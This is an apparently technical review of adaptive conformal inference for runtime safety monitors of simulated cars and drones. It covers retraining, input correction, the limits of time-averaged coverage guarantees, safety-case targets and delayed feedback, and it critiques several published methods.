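Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps its long-run coverage with any forecaster, but a bad forecaster makes the threshold large. If the corridor car's threshold is 0.11 m, the alarm stays off as long as the predicted path keeps more than 0.41 m from both walls, which leaves a strip 68 cm wide in the middle of the corridor. If the forecast errors grow until ACI raises the threshold to 0.40 m, the strip shrinks to 10 cm. The monitor then raises an alarm at almost every step of a drive that may be safe, although coverage is still 90%.

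The threshold can come down again only if the forecasts improve. Lin and colleagues therefore combine ACI with incremental learning, which trains a model on new data while trying to preserve what it learned before.

### One step of the monitor

The monitor has a set of trajectory predictors, each paired with a description of the kind of motion it learned from. At first there is only one, trained on familiar runs. At every time step $t$, the monitor goes through the same sequence:

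1. It compares the last five states with each stored kind of motion and picks the predictor whose kind fits best.
2. That predictor forecasts the next five states, and the monitor computes their robustness value $\hat\rho_t$.
3. The monitor now knows the outcome of the forecast it made five steps ago. It computes that forecast's score, $R_t = \hat\rho_{t-5} - \rho_{t-5}$, and adds it to the list of past scores.
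4. It takes the threshold $C_t$ from the list at level $1-\delta_t$, counts a miss if $R_t$ exceeds $C_t$, and adjusts $\delta_t$ by the ACI update.
5. If the size of $R_t$ exceeds a limit τ, it stores the ten states that made up the forecast's input and outcome as a training example.
6. It raises an alarm if $\hat\rho_t < C_t$.

The last three operations begin only after step 15, when the list contains a few scores. Suppose the monitor predicted a robustness value of 0.20 m five steps ago and the true value was 0.05 m, so the score is 0.15 m. If the threshold is 0.11 m, this is a miss and the error level drops by 0.0045. If τ is 0.08 m, the monitor also stores the case. The threshold allows only for forecasts that were too optimistic, but τ applies to errors in both directions, since forecasts that are too pessimistic cause false alarms.

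The published pseudocode computes the threshold's rank from the time step $t$, but the list holds only $t-10$ scores. Followed literally, the pseudocode would keep the threshold infinite until about step 100, so an implementation should compute the rank from the length of the list.

### Training on the worst forecasts

Lin and colleagues set τ at the 80% quantile of the errors in familiar runs for the corridor car and at the median for the race car. Without shift, the monitor would therefore store 20% of cases for the corridor car and 50% for the race car. Under shift, it stored 30 to 44% for the corridor car and 76 to 84% for the race car.

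Training happens in a later stage. K-means clustering sorts the stored cases into groups of similar trajectories, each represented by its average. The method keeps the groups with a large share of high-error cases. For each of these, it fine-tunes the original predictor on the group's cases and adds the resulting new predictor to the set.

The monitor keeps the old predictors because a neural network tends to lose earlier skills when it trains on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In an example with three missing LIDAR rays, the original predictor forecast badly at corners. The retrained one did better at corners but worse on the straight sections, so the monitor switches between the two as the car drives. The long-run coverage bound still holds under switching because it applies to any sequence of scores.

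As an alternative to clustering, *Multi-model Ensemble Conformal Prediction in Dynamic Environments* (2024) picks a suitable predictor at each step while keeping coverage valid. *Enhanced Multi-model Online Conformal Prediction* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) first narrows the candidates to an effective subset, which makes the prediction sets smaller and reduces computation.

### Two simulated cars

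For the corridor car, Lin and colleagues simulated 407 familiar runs of up to 200 steps from various starting positions and headings. They used 65% for training, 15% for validation and calibration, and 20% for testing. The predictor was a network with two layers of 200 neurons. They then simulated 200 runs for each of four sensor faults: three missing rays, five missing rays, and random noise of up to 0.9 or up to 1.0 added to the readings. All the faulty runs started from the same point, 9 m before a corner.

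In the second study, a neural controller steers a race car along a two-lane track. It takes in two grids of 3 m cells, which mark nearby vehicles and the road surface. The controller trained with one other vehicle, and the shifted tests had up to two, three, four or five. The car had to stay more than 5.4 m from every other vehicle. The predictor was AgentFormer, a transformer that models how vehicles influence each other's movements. After dropping runs shorter than 25 steps, the researchers had 67 runs in the familiar setting and 85 to 99 in each shifted setting.

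They compared their method with a plain forecast with no error margin and with three kinds of conformal threshold. The table gives averages over ten trials. Timeliness can be at most five steps.

| Setting | Measure | Plain forecast | Standard conformal | Robust conformal | ACI | ACI with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, no fault | Recall | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.90 | – |
| | Precision | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.56 | – |
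| | Timeliness | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 | – |
| Corridor, five rays missing | Recall | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| | Precision | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| | Timeliness | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Corridor, noise up to 1.0 | Recall | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | Precision | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| | Timeliness | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Race track, up to five other vehicles | Recall | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
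| | Precision | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| | Timeliness | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Some of these averages come from trials with widely varying results. In the corridor without a fault, the standard deviation of recall was 0.33 for the plain forecast and 0.15 for ACI. On the race track with familiar traffic, standard conformal prediction and ACI performed almost identically, with a recall of 0.96 and a precision of about 0.75.

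### Why precision rose in one setting and fell in another

The averages can be converted to rough counts per 100 dangerous steps. With five rays missing, ACI alone raised about 61 alarms, 5 of them needless, and missed 44 dangerous steps. After retraining, it raised about 124 alarms, 30 of them needless, and missed 6. With heavy noise, ACI alone raised about 157 alarms, 61 of them needless, and retraining reduced this to about 124, 26 of them needless. ACI alone had raised too few alarms with missing rays and too many under noise, and retraining brought the two monitors to nearly the same performance.

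The score distributions in the paper's appendix explain the different starting points. With rays missing, the scores had thin tails and an average close to that of the calibration scores. The standard threshold still covered 88% of forecasts, so ACI had almost nothing to correct, and its recall was 0.56, the same as standard conformal prediction. But the forecasts were worst at the corners, where collisions are most likely, and the coverage figure hid this because it included many easy steps on the straight sections. Retraining on the high-error cases improved the forecasts at the corners.

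Under heavy noise, larger prediction errors reduced the standard method's coverage to 72%. ACI used a larger threshold, which caught nearly every violation but also caused many needless alarms. Retraining then cut the average distance between forecast and true positions from 0.095 to 0.055 m, close to the 0.052 m measured on familiar runs, so ACI could use a smaller threshold.

Lin and colleagues attribute the loss of precision with missing rays to a shortage of training data. Only 30% of the cases exceeded τ, against 44% under heavy noise, and the position error fell only from 0.103 to 0.081 m, so ACI had to keep a wide margin. This can explain why precision did not improve, but not why it fell from 0.92 to 0.76, since the forecasts were worse before retraining. Precision was high before retraining because the monitor missed almost half of the dangerous steps and raised alarms mainly in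 obvious cases.

The training settings also differed. For missing rays, the researchers gave runs that ended in a crash 80% of the weight in the training loss. For noise, where crashes were less common, they gave crash runs no weight. A predictor trained mainly on crashes will probably forecast more of them, which raises recall and lowers precision, while training only on safe runs should do the reverse. The researchers report no test of how much this choice mattered. An engineer also could not easily choose the weight in advance, because the right value depends on a fault that has not yet occurred.

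Better forecasts did not always make the monitor much more precise. On the race track with up to five other vehicles, retraining reduced the position error from 0.634 to 0.268 m, but precision rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. The error was then lower than the 0.332 m in familiar traffic, yet precision was still below the 0.67 of standard conformal prediction. One reason may be that the robustness value depends on the nearest vehicle at the worst of five steps, so a single bad forecast can cause a false alarm.

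Retraining also helped the methods without ACI. The coverage of standard conformal prediction rose from 72% to 87% under heavy noise and from 64% to 83% with five other vehicles, though it did not reach 90% in either case.

### The comparison with robust conformal prediction

For the robust method, Lin and colleagues set the permitted shift ε as high as their calibration data allowed, 0.08 in the corridor and 0.03 on the race track. Using the same method as Zhao and colleagues, they then estimated the actual shift in the scores. The total variation distance was 0.21 with five rays missing, 0.24 with heavy noise and 0.45 with five other vehicles. Since ε must stay below δ, which was 0.1, no choice of ε would have covered these shifts.

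The estimated distance exceeded the limit even on familiar runs, at 0.14 in the corridor and 0.16 on the race track. Part of this may be estimation error, because the calibration sets held one score per run, about 61 for the corridor and 10 for the race track. With samples that small, the estimated distance is well above zero even if the distribution has not changed. The largest estimates are harder to explain this way.

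The robust method's reported results are hard to reconcile with its definition. Its threshold is a higher quantile of the same calibration scores, so it should cover at least as many forecasts as the standard threshold and raise at least as many alarms. But in the corridor without a fault, Lin and colleagues report coverage of 41% for the robust method and 92% for the standard one, and the robust method also has lower recall in every setting. They do not explain this. The experiments support the claim that the shift was too large for the robust guarantee, but the discrepancy makes them poor evidence of how a robust monitor would have performed.

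### What the two studies leave open

All the runs were simulated, and the monitor had the exact positions of everything, including the other vehicles. The near-perfect timeliness scores do not show whether five steps are enough to brake.

Lin and colleagues checked their coverage bound, and their theorem about runs without alarms, only for the monitor without retraining. Measured coverage stayed within the ACI bound on familiar and shifted data. The bound should also hold with retraining, but the checks do not show how coverage behaves in the steps after a new predictor replaces the old one. They also do not specify how they divided the shifted runs between retraining and testing, which matters because a predictor does better on runs it was trained on.

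Computation is another obstacle. In the corridor study, retraining took 2,000 to 4,000 passes over the stored data. Lin and Lee write that the method can run in real time once its computation becomes more efficient.

### Discarding old scores after each update

After retraining, the monitor still has scores that measure the errors of a predictor it may no longer use. Lin and colleagues' algorithm keeps these scores in its list, so the threshold can stay high for some time after the forecasts have improved. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) discard them in *Neural Barriers*. Their system controls a small drone with a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative wherever the drone is safe. At each step, among the commands that keep this function from falling below zero, the controller picks the one closest to the desired command. This requires a model of the drone's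 motion. Wind makes the model inaccurate, so a neural network learns the difference between the model and the observed motion.

The system recomputes commands 100 times a second and the error bound 10 times a second, and it retrains the network about twice a second. The controller plans for the worst error within the bound. Whenever a new network is ready, the system clears its list of calibration scores and refills it with that network's errors on data that arrive afterwards. The network has not trained on these data, so the system does not need to hold back training data for calibration. The system's overall prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions of the latest three networks.

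With 100 measurements and two updates a second, emptying the list at each update leaves at most about 50 scores, but a 99% coverage target requires at least 99. In simulation, Pan and colleagues aimed for only 60% coverage because a higher target made the controller too cautious at the start. The bound covered 57 to 67% of the true errors when the network learned during flight, and there were no collisions, though coverage fell below the target during roughly the first ten seconds. When the disturbance changed over time, a tuned adaptive controller without a neural network spent more than 40% of the time too close to an obstacle.

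They also flew a real 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight against a 7.6 m/s wind, with a 90% target. The quadrotor had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles.

| Controller | Share of time too close (%) | Average distance from the limit (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learning | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive, without a neural network (two versions) | 53 | 0.06 |
| Neural, first trained after 500 measurements | 1.43 | 0.18 |
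| Neural, first trained after 2,400 measurements | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Retraining let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the worst-case controller did, but with brief violations. Pan and colleagues claim to guarantee coverage at the full target level. However, they use the weighted method of Barber and colleagues, whose theorem guarantees only the target level minus a loss for drift, so their claim is stronger than the theorem supports when the wind changes.

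*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes slow adaptation to the way most methods train and update their models, and proposes retrospective updates. A naive implementation would require repeated retraining, with computing time growing as the fourth power of the number of training cases, so doubling the data would take 16 times as long. The paper seeks a method that requires less computation.

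### Correcting the input instead

Engineers can also keep the trained network fixed and change its inputs. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes methods that update a model during operation from methods that make the input resemble the training data, and notes that most progress has come on perception benchmarks.

*DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method of the latter kind, called SuperStAR, for image classifiers. It relies on natural shifts persisting, as snow does from one camera frame to the next. The system collects a batch of images and measures its Wasserstein distance from a clean validation set. A small network then picks up to five corrections in sequence from a library of eight, including denoising filters, contrast adjustments and an option to do nothing. It bases its choices only on the batch's average brightness, contrast and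 entropy. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards corrections that bring the batch closer to the clean images and penalises those that change the pictures too much. A separate classifier blocks the process when distance seems to be a poor guide to accuracy.

Lin, Jang and colleagues prove that the classifier's error rate on corrected images exceeds its error rate on clean images by at most the total variation distance between the two sets, provided the corrections don't change what the images show. However, the network is trained to minimise the Wasserstein distance, which can be small when the total variation distance is large, so the theorem does not guarantee any level of accuracy in operation.

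They tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption. For a standard classifier with 74.5% accuracy on clean images, the correction raised accuracy under shot noise, a grainy kind of interference, from 28.6% to 42.8%. It lowered accuracy on snow by 1.0 to 1.8 points, depending on the classifier, and took no action on blur, which the blocking classifier usually rejected. On fog, a contrast adjustment would have gained about 4 points for one classifier, but the stopping rules ended the process too early. The method can correct only the kinds of corruption its library covers, and a larger library makes training harder. It also needs a batch of shifted images before it can respond, which may be too slow for a car approaching an obstacle.

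Similar ideas exist for robots. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) describes a method that edits the camera image to reduce the effect of visual distractions without changing the model's weights. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) replaces an unfamiliar observation with one from the training data that is functionally similar.

Lin and Lee propose safety monitoring and input correction as two parts of one approach, so that a machine under distribution shift can keep acting instead of abstaining. They evaluate the two separately, the monitor on simulated cars and the correction on image classifiers. Combining them would raise a further calibration problem. If the correction changes how the controller drives, it also changes the trajectories the monitor must forecast, but the monitor's past scores come from the uncorrected car.

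## What a time-averaged guarantee says about safety

Retraining can improve the corridor car's forecasts, but its alarm still relies on the guarantee from adaptive conformal inference (ACI) that about 10% of forecasts miss over a long run. An engineer wants to know how often the car breaks the safety rule without a warning, but can infer little about that from the long-run miss rate.

### Coverage without information

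A monitor can reach 90% coverage without making a forecast if it repeats a cycle of nine infinite thresholds and one that always misses. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call this "cheating" in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. The monitor raises an alarm at nine steps out of ten and stays silent at the tenth, whatever the car does. If 20 of 1,000 steps are dangerous and fall evenly across the cycle, it raises 900 alarms, 18 of them justified, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 2%. If the guarantee limits only excess misses, a monitor that always raises an alarm also satisfies it.

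ACI usually does much better than the empty rule because it adjusts its threshold in response to the errors it observes. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes the difference precise with the pinball loss. For a 90% target, this loss is 0.9 for each metre the threshold is too low and 0.1 for each metre it is too high. Suppose every error is 0.1 m and none could exceed 1 m. A fixed threshold of 0.1 m then has zero loss, while the empty rule, which alternates between 1 m and 0 m, has a loss of 0.09 at every step, or 90 after 1,000 steps. If ACI updates the threshold directly and uses a well-chosen step size, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed threshold by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

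The coverage theorem establishes none of this, because its proof ignores the threshold's size except where an infinite threshold is certain to cover the outcome. A low loss does not imply coverage either. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example with a 50% coverage target, in which the true errors alternate between 0.5 and 1 and the thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. Each threshold is 0.1 too low, while the best fixed threshold is off by 0.25 on average. The alternating thresholds therefore have the lower loss, yet they never cover an outcome. Researchers have to prove low loss and coverage separately, and ACI has both.

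ACI can still come close to the empty rule on hard data. Bastani and colleagues took 20 years of stock returns and sorted the days by score instead of date, so that each error was larger than the last. ACI kept its long-run coverage by predicting the full range of values on most days. Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) proves that on arbitrary sequences, any method whose intervals stay close in length to the shortest fixed interval with the right coverage must exceed the target miss rate by a multiplicative factor. On exchangeable data, a method can have both short intervals and nearly correct coverage.

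### Misses that gather at dangerous moments

If a monitor gives no warning before a violation, that counts as a miss. A monitor with 90% coverage is allowed 100 misses in 1,000 steps, so if 20 of those steps are dangerous, it can miss all 20. If misses fell at random, it would miss about two of them. With a step size of 0.005, ACI's allowance for initialization raises the permitted number of misses from 100 to 120.

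If a share π of all steps is dangerous, long-run coverage limits the miss rate at dangerous steps to δ/π. In the example this is 0.1/0.02 = 5, which is no limit because a miss rate cannot exceed 1. To guarantee that the monitor misses at most 10% of dangerous steps in the long run, engineers would have to set δ to 0.1π. The table shows what that requires of ACI with a step size of 0.005 and ten readings per second. The last column applies when a miss occurs while the error level is at its target.

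| Share of steps that are dangerous | Required δ | Fewest past scores for a finite threshold | Constant alarm after one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.002 | 499 | 30 seconds |
| 0.2% | 0.0002 | 4,999 | 8 minutes |
| 0.02% | 0.00002 | 49,999 | 83 minutes |

The alarm lasts so long because a miss lowers the level by almost 0.005, while each hit raises it by only 0.005δ. Safer systems, in which danger is rarer, need a smaller δ, so the alarm lasts longer after each miss.

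Actual misses do tend to cluster where driving is hard. Lin and colleagues plotted coverage and rule satisfaction over time for their simulated cars and found sudden drops when a car reached a hard-to-navigate region, such as a sharp corner. They do not say whether coverage, rule satisfaction or both dropped, but the plotted rates stayed within the theoretical bounds. The lower bound on coverage is only 48% after 50 steps, so coverage can drop sharply early in a run without violating it. The car with five missing LIDAR rays is a clearer case, because its forecasts were worst at the corners even though its overall coverage was close to the target.

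### What a run without alarms shows

Lin and colleagues derive a second theorem from the coverage bound. If the predicted robustness value exceeds the threshold at every step, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} P(\rho_t > 0) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{\delta+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

Here $P(\rho_t > 0)$ is the probability that the car keeps the rule over the five steps after step $t$. The proof starts from the coverage bound, which holds on average for any data. If the forecast is a hit and $\hat\rho_t > C_t$, the true margin must be positive. From this the proof derives that the car is at least as likely to keep the rule as the forecast is to be a hit.

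That last step requires $\hat\rho_t > C_t$ in every run the car could have produced, because the probabilities are taken over all of them. One recorded run without an alarm does not establish this. If some other runs would have set off alarms, a hit can occur together with a violation in those runs, and the inequality between the two probabilities may fail. If the condition did hold in every run, the monitor would never raise an alarm and would not be worth installing.

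A version of the theorem can be proved for a single run by counting misses. ACI limits the number of misses on every sequence of outcomes, provided each outcome arrives before the next forecast. In a run without alarms, every violation is a miss, so the number of steps followed by a violation is also limited. This limit still holds if engineers look only at runs that had no alarm. Lin and colleagues checked their theorem on such runs, and the share of steps that kept the rule stayed above the bound.

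The theorem bounds the share of safe steps, but not the probability that a silent run is safe from start to finish or that the next step is safe. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a run of 200 steps may contain up to 40 steps that precede a violation. If the car drifts out of its safe band just before the end of the run and hits the wall, that uses up perhaps ten of them. Every silent run in a fleet could therefore end in such a crash without contradicting the theorem.

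The same count applies to runs with alarms. In 1,000 steps, at most 120 can have no alarm and be followed by a violation. If the monitor raised no alarm at only 300 steps, a violation could have followed up to 40% of them.

### Coverage in every window of time

A guarantee over every window of a run would at least limit how many misses can occur close together. ACI already gives a weak guarantee of this kind, because its updates can be summed between any two steps. If engineers cap the error level at 0.2, any window of $k$ steps contains at most δ$k$ + (0.2 + γ)/γ misses, with no assumption about the data. For δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this allows 51 misses in 100 steps. Raising γ to 0.1 lowers the limit to 13, but makes the monitor very cautious after every miss.

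Keeping coverage from straying far above or below the target in any window is harder. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), earlier work achieved this for all windows of one chosen width, under smoothness assumptions on the scores and their estimated quantiles. Bhatnagar and colleagues aim for all widths at once. Their method starts a new threshold tracker at every step, gives each a limited lifetime and averages those still active, with more weight on those that have done well recently. After an abrupt change, some trackers will have used only data from the new conditions.

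Without assumptions, the guarantee for every window bounds the excess pinball loss but not the coverage. If no error exceeds $D$, the excess in a window of $k$ steps is at most $15D\sqrt{k(\log T+1)}$. In a run of 10,000 steps, this bound is below the largest possible loss only for windows longer than about 2,800 steps, or nearly five minutes at ten readings per second. The coverage result for every window requires regular score distributions whose quantiles change little within the window. Even then, the coverage error shrinks at best with the fourth root of the window's length.

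The same paper also reports coverage in the worst 20-step window of each of 4,227 daily time series, with a 90% target. With a tree-based forecaster, coverage in that window was off by an average of 47 percentage points for standard conformal prediction and 21 points for the paper's own method. An error of 21 points corresponds to about six misses in 20 steps. With 120 test steps per series, a perfectly calibrated method with independent misses would typically have four or five in its worst window, so some of the error is due to chance.

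### Coverage within named situations

Engineers who know the situations in which forecasts are poor can ask for 90% coverage in each of them. Ramalingam and colleagues extend the direct threshold update to groups of situations. Each group has its own number, and the threshold is the sum of the numbers of all the groups that apply. For a corner in the rain, the monitor adds the "corner" and "rain" numbers. A miss there raises both numbers, and a hit lowers both slightly.

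If the groups do not overlap, this amounts to running a separate ACI for each. With errors between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, each group may have up to 21 more misses than its target allows, or 2.1 percentage points in a group of 1,000 steps. The proven bound is much weaker when groups overlap. For three groups in a run of 10,000 steps, it allows a deviation of 62 percentage points in a group of 1,000 steps, which is too loose to be useful. In experiments, the deviations within groups were much smaller than the bound. Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture that a better bound holds for groups with clear-cut membership, but could not prove it.

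Bastani and colleagues also require correct coverage within each range of threshold values. This excludes the empty rule, because coverage at the steps with an infinite threshold would be 100% instead of 90%. Their method divides the possible thresholds into ranges and tracks, for each group, how far coverage in each range is above or below the target. At each step it looks for two neighbouring ranges whose weighted errors have opposite signs, one too cautious and one too lax, and picks a threshold at random near their border.

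The scores must not concentrate on single values, which engineers can ensure by adding a little random noise. A larger drawback is that the guarantee tightens slowly. With 4 groups and 20 ranges, the proven bound on the deviation falls below 10 points only after about 140,000 steps in the same group and range, even ignoring other factors that loosen it. Bastani and colleagues attribute part of this to their analysis, and the method did better in practice. In the test on stock returns, they added different disturbances to 20 overlapping groups of trading days. Their method kept the right coverage in each group, while ACI did not.

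Both methods work only with groups whose membership is known when the monitor makes its forecast, such as steps in corners, in rain or with a small predicted margin. This excludes the group that matters most for safety, steps that end in a violation, because its membership is known only afterwards. The guarantees are also of little use for very small groups. With an allowance of 21 extra misses, every step in a group of 20 could be a miss.

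### Coverage given the past

The strongest guarantee is that, with the current threshold and given everything observed so far, the next forecast misses with probability at most 10%. Counting past misses does not establish this, since a threshold with a 30% chance of missing may hit several times in a row. No method with finite thresholds can guarantee this at every step under arbitrary shift. If the scores are independent and their distribution changes rarely, the drift-detecting recalibration of Liang and colleagues keeps the average gap between the miss probability and 10% small. Small gaps at each step also imply good long-run coverage, but the converse is false, and the empty rule is a counterexample.

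Fang drops the independence assumption and controls the average of these hidden probabilities instead. With, say, 95% confidence, the average stays within the target at all times simultaneously. The method runs ACI on a count of misses inflated by a statistical margin for chance and a reserve for a sudden shift. Because one unforeseen shift can make a miss almost certain, the monitor may issue a finite threshold only when the average would stay within the target even if a miss were certain. Until then, the alarm must stay on. With a 10% target, this lasts for the first nine steps.

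The margin for chance stays large for much longer. With one of the formulas that Fang considers, it takes up 61 of the 100 misses that the target permits after 1,000 finite thresholds, and 199 of the 1,000 permitted after 10,000. The monitor has to be correspondingly more cautious than ordinary ACI. Fang also covers averages over recent windows, but the loss of efficiency never disappears for windows of fixed length.

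### Targets for cars and aircraft

Safety engineering for vehicles works with much smaller numbers. For large aircraft, certifiers accept a failure condition that could destroy the aircraft only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For cars, the strictest level of ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Both address software design errors mainly through requirements on the development process, so neither figure is a target for a neural network's mistakes. Another car standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera misreading a scene. Under it, developers set and justify their own acceptance criteria.

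A 10% error rate at ten forecasts per second means 3,600 misses an hour, but most are harmless, so the error rate cannot be compared directly with an accident rate. To estimate the accident rate, engineers need to know how often dangerous situations arise and how often the monitor misses them. Suppose a car gets into a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, every missed one ends in a serious accident, and every alarm prevents the accident. To keep serious accidents to one in 100 million hours, the monitor may miss only one dangerous situation in 100,000. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 such situations without a miss, or 300 million hours of driving.

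Luo and colleagues proved a 5% miss rate for a monitor by calibrating it on unsafe examples. Such a monitor would reduce accidents twentyfold, but they would still be 5,000 times too frequent. To close that gap, the controller would have to make dangerous situations that much rarer. Those that remained would then probably differ from the recorded ones, which would undermine the calibration. ACI's coverage bound does not guarantee even a 5% miss rate, because it does not limit the miss rate at dangerous moments.

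### A monitor's place in a safety case

Manufacturers present such reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Herd and colleagues point out that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is usually neither available nor required. Safety cases combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. In Herd and colleagues' framework, each component has a contract that contains assumptions about its operating conditions, such as how often it rains, and a separate guarantee for each combination of conditions.

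The framework was tested on a network that detects objects in driving images. The network found 65% of the people across all conditions, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. For each situation, the framework calculates an uncertainty of 2/($n$ + 2) from $n$ observations, which is 8% for the 22 foggy cases and 0.05% for the 4,242 people in images from clear days. A low detection rate with low uncertainty calls for a better network, whereas high uncertainty calls for more testing or a ban on driving in those conditions.

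Engineers could treat a monitor the same way, replacing the detection rate with the share of dangerous events that triggered a timely alarm. A threshold calibrated on unsafe examples would support a claim about missed violations. Robust conformal prediction would support a claim about forecasts, with the permitted shift ε listed among the assumptions. ACI would support only a claim about the average forecast over a long deployment.

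If ACI's error level stays near zero in one kind of situation during operation, the forecasts there are worse than the past scores suggest, and the manufacturer can restrict driving in those conditions until engineers have investigated. A persistently low level would be a reason to doubt Herd and colleagues' assumption that a component's failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. The monitor must also identify the situation correctly. When the researchers deliberately labeled clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic, and with only 22 genuine cases a few wrong entries were enough to shift it.

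## When the true outcome arrives late or never

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts the threshold after comparing each forecast with what happened. For a forecast of the next H steps, that comparison can only be made H steps later. If the alarm makes the car brake, the comparison may never be possible, because nobody sees what would have happened without braking.

### Five steps behind

The table shows the timeline for H = 5, with the first forecast at step 1.

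| Step | Steps covered by the new forecast | Forecast whose outcome becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–6 | none |
| 2 | 3–7 | none |
| 3 | 4–8 | none |
| 4 | 5–9 | none |
| 5 | 6–10 | none |
| 6 | 7–11 | the one from step 1 |
| 7 | 8–12 | the one from step 2 |

The monitor issues five forecasts before it can score the first. From then on, four earlier forecasts are still unscored whenever it decides about the current one. If the floor suddenly becomes slippery, five forecasts in a row can miss before the first miss affects the threshold.

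For an "always" rule, the monitor can confirm some misses before the last step, because the smallest margin so far can never increase. Suppose the predicted value was 0.30 m, the threshold was 0.11 m, and the car's margin has shrunk to 0.15 m after two of the five steps. The final error will be at least 0.15 m, so the monitor could count the miss three steps early, though it would still need all five steps to confirm a hit.

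### Which forecast the guarantee covers

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual way to handle the delay. Its controller steers a drone around moving obstacles and keeps a separate error threshold for each number of steps it forecasts ahead. At step $t$, it computes a time-lagged score for the forecast of the present moment that it made τ steps earlier.

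For τ = 1, the test is sound because it compares the forecast with the threshold that the controller used for it. For longer horizons, the threshold has since changed. Dixit and colleagues write that applying the lagged result to the current forecast would require independent, identically distributed errors. They acknowledge that their errors are not, but still call the result a good measure. Their theorem covers only one-step errors, which is enough for their controller because it replans at every step, as long as its planning problem always has a solution. They simulated a drone dodging a frisbee 1,000 times per setting. The planning problem stayed solvable in 81 to 84% of runs, and the drone avoided the frisbee in at least 99% of those.

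A monitor needs more than the tenth of a second of warning that a one-step guarantee gives. Lin and colleagues apply the lagged score to the robustness value of the whole five-step window. They state a lemma on average coverage for the forecast made at step $t$ with the threshold $C_t$, and cite the one-step result in its proof. But their algorithm compares $C_t$ with the error of the forecast made at step $t-5$. It therefore counts hits and misses for pairs of old forecasts and new thresholds that were never used together to decide on an alarm.

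The two counts can differ widely. Suppose the monitor updates its threshold directly, adding 0.045 m after a miss and subtracting 0.005 m after a hit. Forecast errors alternate between five steps at 0.138 m and five steps at 0.05 m, as they might on a track with evenly spaced corners. The lagged test can settle into a ten-step cycle. It records one miss at a threshold of 0.110 m, then nine hits as the threshold falls from 0.155 to 0.115 m, so the recorded miss rate is 10%. But whenever the current forecast has a large error, the monitor is scoring a small error from five steps earlier, and the threshold is between 0.135 and 0.115 m. All five large errors exceed the threshold in force when the monitor made the forecast, so the true miss rate is 50%.

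The misses in this example are at most 2.3 cm, and real driving is rarely so regular. If conditions change slowly, the threshold barely moves in five steps and the two counts nearly agree. The published pseudocode has a second weakness. It adds the old score to the list before taking the threshold from that list, so when the threshold is the largest score, the test records a hit whatever the error was.

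The bound on violations without an alarm depends on this count, so it no longer follows under the lagged test. To fix this, the monitor can store each forecast with the threshold it used, then test the error against that threshold when the outcome arrives.

### What the delay costs

With that repair, a guarantee for any data sequence is again possible. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version in which the error level for each forecast depends on the level and outcome of the forecast H steps earlier. For H = 5, forecasts 1, 6, 11 and so on form one chain, forecasts 2, 7, 12 another, and there are five chains in all. Each chain is an ordinary ACI without delay, running at a fifth of the speed. Adding up the five separate bounds gives

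$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t-\delta\right| \le \frac{1}{\gamma T}\sum_{\theta=1}^{H}\max\{\delta_1^{(\theta)},\,1-\delta_1^{(\theta)}\}+\frac{H}{T},$$

where $\delta_1^{(\theta)}$ is the starting level of chain θ. With δ = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and H = 5, the right side is 905/$T$. Most of that allows for excessive caution. The same argument limits excess misses to 21 per chain, or 105 in total.

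Convergence therefore takes five times as long. The possible shortfall in coverage drops to one percentage point after 10,500 steps (17.5 minutes) instead of 2,100 (3.5 minutes). For a single run of 200 steps, the guaranteed coverage is only 37.5%. If every forecast misses, all the chains reach an infinite threshold after about 115 steps instead of 23. The chains share one list of scores, however, so large new errors raise all their thresholds sooner. A larger step size restores the speed, but each miss then moves its chain's level further. With γ = 0.025, the five chains together allow 25 extra misses, and a single miss lowers its chain's level from 0.1 to 0.0775.

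Separate chains are not the only option. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, also analyse a single threshold that changes whenever an outcome arrives. If errors lie between 0 and $B$, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{B}{\eta T}+\frac{d_{\max}+1}{T},$$

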